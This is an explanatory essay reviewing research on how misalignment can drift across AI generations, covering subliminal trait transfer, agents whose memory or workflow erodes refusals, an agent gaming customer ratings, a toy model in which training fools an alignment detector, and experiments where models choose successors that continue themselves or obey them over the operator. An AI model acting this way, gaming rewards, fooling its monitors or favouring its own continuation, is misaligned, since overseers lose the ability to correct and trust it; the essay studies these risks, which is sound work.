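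A developer can look for neutral answers in the data, but in subliminal learning a trait passes from teacher to student through data that appears unrelated to it. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the *Nature* study by Cloud and colleagues that established the effect. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree and had it produce only numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

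van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher to love a certain animal or person.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes badly formatted sequences, and 10,000 of the rest become training data.
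4. A student that starts from the same model trains on them, while a control student trains on numbers from a model without the system prompt.

The effect varied widely across traits and models. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on numbers from teachers with a preference for a politician also made Qwen less likely to decline to name a favourite. But Qwen became less likely to choose elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

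Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the trait. A simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, when trained to separate the teacher's number sequences from the control's.

### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. Their theoretical explanation is that if both began from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

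Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which similarities between teacher and student matter for subliminal learning. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any control student was. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among those students.

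| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point makes the effect far stronger but is not necessary. Between Pythia and OLMo, which are different model families, 14% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

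Tang and colleagues also found that the strength of a teacher's preference only imperfectly predicts how much of it the student acquires. When a teacher learned its preference from documents written in the first person, the preference became stronger but less of it reached the student. Testing a teacher for a trait may therefore not show how much of it the next generation will acquire.

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a starting point, as successive generations of a model often do. Some remedies for other kinds of drift may therefore work less well here. Restarting each generation from the same base model still gives teacher and student the same starting weights, and filtering for correct answers would not remove a trait that is transmitted through correct answers.

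However, these experiments cover a single transfer from a teacher that already had the trait, usually a simple preference, so they do not show whether a trait grows or fades over several generations. In progressive misalignment, by contrast, the original model lacked the trait, which appeared only as the loop went on.

### Agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow

A language-model agent, which uses software to carry out tasks, can change between versions even if its weights stay the same. It may store lessons from past tasks, write new tools, or reorganise the steps it follows. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such self-improvement "misevolution" when its results are unintended and harmful. They compared agents before and after several kinds of change, then tried simple fixes.

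| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first row is for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Absolute Zero, a loop in which a model sets itself programming tasks and Python supplies the answers. All four Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, and one built for coding went from refusing 31.3% of requests for malicious code to 0.6%. The reward depended only on Python's answers, so it did nothing to preserve refusals. Safety declined gradually in the two models they followed over 200 training steps.

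It is unclear how much of this decline comes from the model setting its own tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened refusals. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered most, but not all, of the loss in the table.

An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures became less safe. It completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of tests overall after training, up from 39.5% before. On phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

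A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B became less safe through memory alone, without any training. It summarised strategies from three rounds of software tasks, and these summaries were added to its prompt. Its refusal rate then fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of malicious requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

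Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun giving refunds to earn good ratings. Its effective objective had drifted from serving customers properly to pleasing whoever gave the rating.

In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the sequence of steps that gave the best results on coding problems. The winning sequence had the model write three answers and then combine them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most dangerous one. The share of malicious requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

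Shao and colleagues gave agents based on eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for the first task might be unsafe to reuse in the second. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The test had no earlier version for comparison, so this is evidence of poor security practice more than of drift. However, an unsafe tool stays in the toolset for later use. Agents were even worse at spotting malicious code hidden in other people's software. The best model refused to turn such software into a tool in only 7.3% of cases, which rose to 69% when it was told to check for safety first.

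Safety flaws can be hard to remove once later versions build on them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, describes coding agents that picked up unsafe instructions from tampered benchmarks and passed them on to their descendants, even after further rounds on clean tasks. It is not known how common this is or whether the instructions eventually fade. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to a problem with choosing which version to improve next. If old scores still count after new tests expose a flaw, the flawed version can rank above a correct repair.

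### Twenty steps within tolerance

Developers can miss a gradual decline if they compare each generation only with the one before. Suppose the first generation refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the developers accept a new one if its refusal rate is no more than 2% below its predecessor's. If every generation loses exactly 2%, the rate after twenty steps is

0.99 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.66

The model now complies with 34% of harmful requests instead of 1%, even though every generation passed its check. If the developers had compared each generation with the first, using the same 2% tolerance, the second step would have failed, because the total loss was already 4%. Even a tolerance of 10% would have stopped the chain at the sixth step. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point with a loss of 1% per generation, which adds up to about 40% after 50 generations.

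Some tolerance for small drops in the refusal rate is necessary because test results vary by chance. If two models each refuse 90% of the time, their measured rates on a test of 440 requests will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. A developer who rejected every model with a drop of that size would reject many that were no worse. The chance error is about the same whether a model is compared with the first generation or the previous one, but real losses add up over generations, so they eventually stand out in the comparison with the first.

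In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measure drift from the first model during repeated self-training. Their index combines changes in the meaning of answers (weighted 0.38), their statistical distribution (0.29), their format (0.21) and their vocabulary (0.12). Self-training stops if the index passes a threshold, which they set using examples that people had labelled as drift or not. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The index rose early, then levelled off, and its average stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three types of task, below the threshold of 0.44. Scores improved by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics, but only 4% in truthfulness.

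This is weak evidence that the monitoring prevented drift. The loop improved answers by giving the model new prompts, and the paper describes no weight training. There was also no run without monitoring for comparison. The paper gives the share of tasks that stabilised as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

The index can also miss important failures. On the truthfulness tasks, its average was well below the threshold, yet separate checks recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications. It can also raise false alarms because it counts improvements as drift, as does the drift magnitude of Bhatia and colleagues. For example, the safety training by Fu and colleagues improved how Qwen3-8B answered harmful requests, which an index of this kind could count as drift. Tests of specific behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, also show the direction of the change.

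A model that stays close to the first generation also keeps its faults. Phi-4 complied with 26% of the requests in SORRY-Bench before any self-training, and a successor with no measurable drift would comply at about the same rate.

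## AI systems that help train their successors

In most self-training loops, a model influences its successor in one or two ways, such as by supplying opponents, questions or labels. Models at the leading AI companies now influence their successors in many more ways. They write code and training data, grade answers, review changes to software and run experiments, while people mostly choose the goals and decide which results to trust.

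### What models do at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the most detailed public account. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. By September, its share of code contributions was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

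Claude also does parts of the research:

| Work | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Coding sessions on open-ended problems | 76% succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | A Claude model |
| Suggesting the next step in a research session | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | A Claude model that saw how the session ended |
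| Reviewing code changes | Would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | The record of those incidents |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the first row four times faster. The third row overstates the models' ability, because Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic thinks the main advantage people still have is research judgement, such as knowing which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

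In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public figures on how much AI research and development the AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for the AI's share of the work in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February. Both estimates rely on ratings by the company's own models.

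OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what needs doing. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meanwhile, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

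### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence on how much this speeds up development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the previous one.

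The estimate is rough: the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so a year of earlier progress would now take between four and eleven months. Including models from other companies lowered the central figure to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

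Outsiders can't check the most important parts. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for direct measurement. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) argued in May that an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

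None of these figures measures objective drift. A faster pace matters for drift because it leaves less time to examine each model before that model starts work on the next, unless testing also speeds up.

### How this loop compares with the others

AI-assisted development and AlphaStar's league are the only loops in the table below with an entry in every column, but most of the protections in AI-assisted development are partial.

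| Loop | External check | Old versions or tests kept | Independent search for weaknesses | Anchor | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | None | None | None | The rules |
| AlphaStar's league | Rules of the game | Almost 900 frozen players | Exploiters | Network that imitates people | The rules |
| R-Zero | None | None | None | No human data | The solver's majority vote |
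| Iterated reward modelling, in its most robust form | Fixed outside model labels new answers | Comparisons from every round | None | Restart from the base model | Learned reward model |
| Recursive self-distillation | None | None | None | None | The previous version |
| AI-assisted development | Program tests and benchmarks, for part of the work | Some tests repeated for every model | Outside evaluators with limited access | Written guidelines, which people revise | People and, increasingly, models |

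The external check is strong for code, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but weak for conduct. A correctness test can show that a grading program runs, but not that the program rewards the right answers.

Anthropic repeats its code-speed test for every model it releases, so later models face the same standard as earlier ones. Many other tests are no longer informative. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, models went from scores in the low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. A test that every model passes can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, but it is still worth keeping because it would reveal a loss of capability.

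The difference from a league is largest in the search for weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiters could play frozen agents any number of times, whereas outside evaluators see only what a company chooses to show them. They can still reach different conclusions from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

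Claude models also judge several of the results Anthropic uses to track Claude. If the judging model changes between generations, a rise in the success rate could come partly from more lenient judging, as happened when Llama models trained on their own judgements. Anthropic's test on the 127 strong moves rules out a judge that always favours the model, but it could miss a small or gradual change in standards.

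Human review could catch such errors, but Anthropic says it has become a bottleneck. If engineers once read every line, and the amount of code then grew eightfold while their reading time stayed the same, they could read only one line in eight. An automated reviewer can read the rest, but if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code, the two probably share some blind spots.

### Where the comparison fails

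In a closed loop, each model learns what to do only from the one before, so if each generation loses 2% of its predecessor's good conduct, the losses compound. Anthropic's developers can return to the same written document, the constitution, for every new Claude. If each generation falls 2% short of that document, the twentieth is no further from it than the first.

Older Claude models help turn the document into training data, so their reading of it affects what the new model learns.

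A developer may also train a new model from fresh base weights. Drift can then pass only through data, code or judgements, and some kinds should weaken considerably. For example, Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's hidden preference transferred much more weakly to students with different starting weights. But Guo and colleagues restarted from the same base model in every generation, and the language still drifted through the text alone.

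A model can also pass an error to later models through the code it writes. If it writes a grading program that gives too much credit for confident answers, the program will reward confidence in every later model until somebody fixes it, whatever weights those models start from.

Finally, there are far fewer generations. An AlphaZero run had about a thousand, whereas a company releases a handful of major models a year. Small losses have fewer chances to accumulate, and people can decide not to release a model. But each step is much larger, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in behaviour is drift or something the developers wanted.

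### Does selection wear out its own tests?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, though it thinks well-aligned models might also find new solutions. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined an argument for the pessimistic view. Their alignment drift hypothesis is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good results on a fixed set of unreliable tests.

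The argument assumes that alignment is a very specific condition. Changes to a model's weights or memory are partly random, and random changes tend to destroy specific conditions. Researchers reported progressive misalignment under recursive self-distillation in 2026, which gives this some support. But Clymer and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning appears mostly benign, although its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. In their own quick experiment, whose results they call inconclusive, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted during fine-tuning, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so.

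A further premise is that selection removes only the misalignment that tests detect. Developers correct the models they catch, but those models can drift again. Models that the tests miss stay as they are, so their share grows. In an invented example, an aligned model has a 5% chance of drifting in each round, and the tests miss one drifted model in ten. If developers restore all the others to alignment, the share of models with hidden misalignment after k rounds is

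1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)ᵏ

This comes to about 10% after 20 rounds and 39% after 100.

That calculation assumes that hidden misalignment is permanent. Clymer and colleagues raise the objection that being misaligned while passing every test is also a very specific condition, so random changes should destroy it too. If models with hidden misalignment returned to alignment at a rate of 4.5% per round, their share would never exceed 10%. The argument therefore works only if random changes are more likely to produce hidden misalignment than to remove it. The usual reason given for expecting this is the counting argument, which holds that far more goals are compatible with hiding misalignment than with being aligned.

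Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The evidence Clymer and colleagues had in 2025 suggested otherwise, since most known cases of misalignment looked like characters from the training data or habits reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals a model had acquired by chance. More capable models might behave differently, because they would be better at working out that hiding their goals helps them achieve those goals.

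The last premise is that fixed tests lose their value under pressure, much as a language model eventually learns to exploit a fixed reward model. Clymer and colleagues built a toy model with four parameters to show how. Leaving out random noise, a detector in it reports

reading = min(1, a + b)

where a is the model's true alignment and b is the detector's bias towards a favourable report. Training can change both. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the result. Since a and b affect the reading equally, half of every correction is real and half goes into fooling the detector.

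Suppose a detector measures alignment as a + b, where a starts at 1 and b at 0, and something occasionally lowers a by 0.2. The first time, the reading falls to 0.8, and training restores it to 1 by raising a to 0.9 and b to 0.1. The next time, a falls to 0.7 and recovers only to 0.8, while b rises to 0.2. After ten such episodes, a is 0 and b is 1, although the reading returned to 1, the value for perfect alignment, after every correction.

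This depends on the detector being as easy to change as the behaviour. Clymer and colleagues note that a detector might rely on internal representations that the model also needs for its work, so fooling it would make the model less capable. When they added a penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. A developer can also keep some tests out of training, which removes the direct pressure on them. Some indirect pressure remains if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes.

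Tests can also be updated. In the invented example with hidden misalignment, a new test every 20 rounds that caught nine in ten of the hidden cases would keep their share below 11% indefinitely. The history of KataGo is less encouraging, because each patch fixed a known attack and the next adversary found another. But it took an independent search to find those attacks and show that the patches were incomplete.

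It is unclear how fast this would happen. In a simulation of 10,000 agents with different tendencies to drift, Clymer and colleagues found that alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. Going from round 10 to round 100 would then reduce alignment no more than going from round 1 to round 10. With fewer slow-drifting agents at the start, much more misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. They concluded that the hypothesis was probably false for the agents of 2025, and guessed that it would prove either wrong or unproblematic in the long run.

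The later self-distillation results make the hypothesis somewhat more plausible, but they involved much smaller models than those the argument mainly concerns.

### What models choose for their successors

Drift could also arise less randomly if a model uses its influence to make its successor resemble itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether this depends on what a model takes "I" to mean. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers: its weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

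The models then answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. In one, the model has built a more capable successor and is about to retire. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, an independent model that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or an independent model that follows the operator. In another, the model prepares the successor's training data, which is split equally among six self-conceptions, and can raise one's share to half.

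| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator | Raised its own self-conception in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% | – |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

A successor can share its predecessor's family, goal or preferences, but not its exact weights or running process. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation far more often than the other two groups, which suggests that they treated the successor as another version of themselves. All five groups usually favoured their own self-conception in the training data. Random choice among the seven options would have favoured it about 14% of the time.

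The 96% for models without added training is only partly reassuring, because their deference depended heavily on the question. In a third situation, the model was the last holder of its preferences and had to choose whether the successor would keep them. The same models chose to preserve their preferences in about 98% of answers, and in 79% they also had the successor trained to identify with those preferences. When they prepared the training data, they left the six groups equal only a third of the time.

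The models only stated these choices and did not build anything. Hao and Ho used a single random seed for each model and did not test whether the effect survives further training. They describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario offered it as one of three available configurations, so a model could have chosen it without meaning to disobey.

The result still matters for how developers describe a model to itself. The choice raises one self-conception from a sixth of the data to a half in a single generation. If the successor made the same choice, the trait could persist without anyone having asked for it. Hao and Ho note that Anthropic's constitution leaves open what exactly Claude is, so a model may form an answer during training that its developers did not choose.

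### Using models to correct models

Models can also help to find and repair misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of correcting older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but separate audits found no such improvement.

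That last result is a small example of a test losing its value that shows why developers need audits that differ from the training material. The better methods also have limits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Agents can now do some of this research themselves. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

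(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score measures how far a result closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would score one half. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

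Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified these failures and could measure them. An agent that is good at lowering a known score could still miss a failure that nobody has defined, and if its methods improve the score without fixing the failure, it will make the test uninformative faster than a human would.

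Choosing what to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. That is only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%, with a chance error of about five percentage points on a test this size. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.
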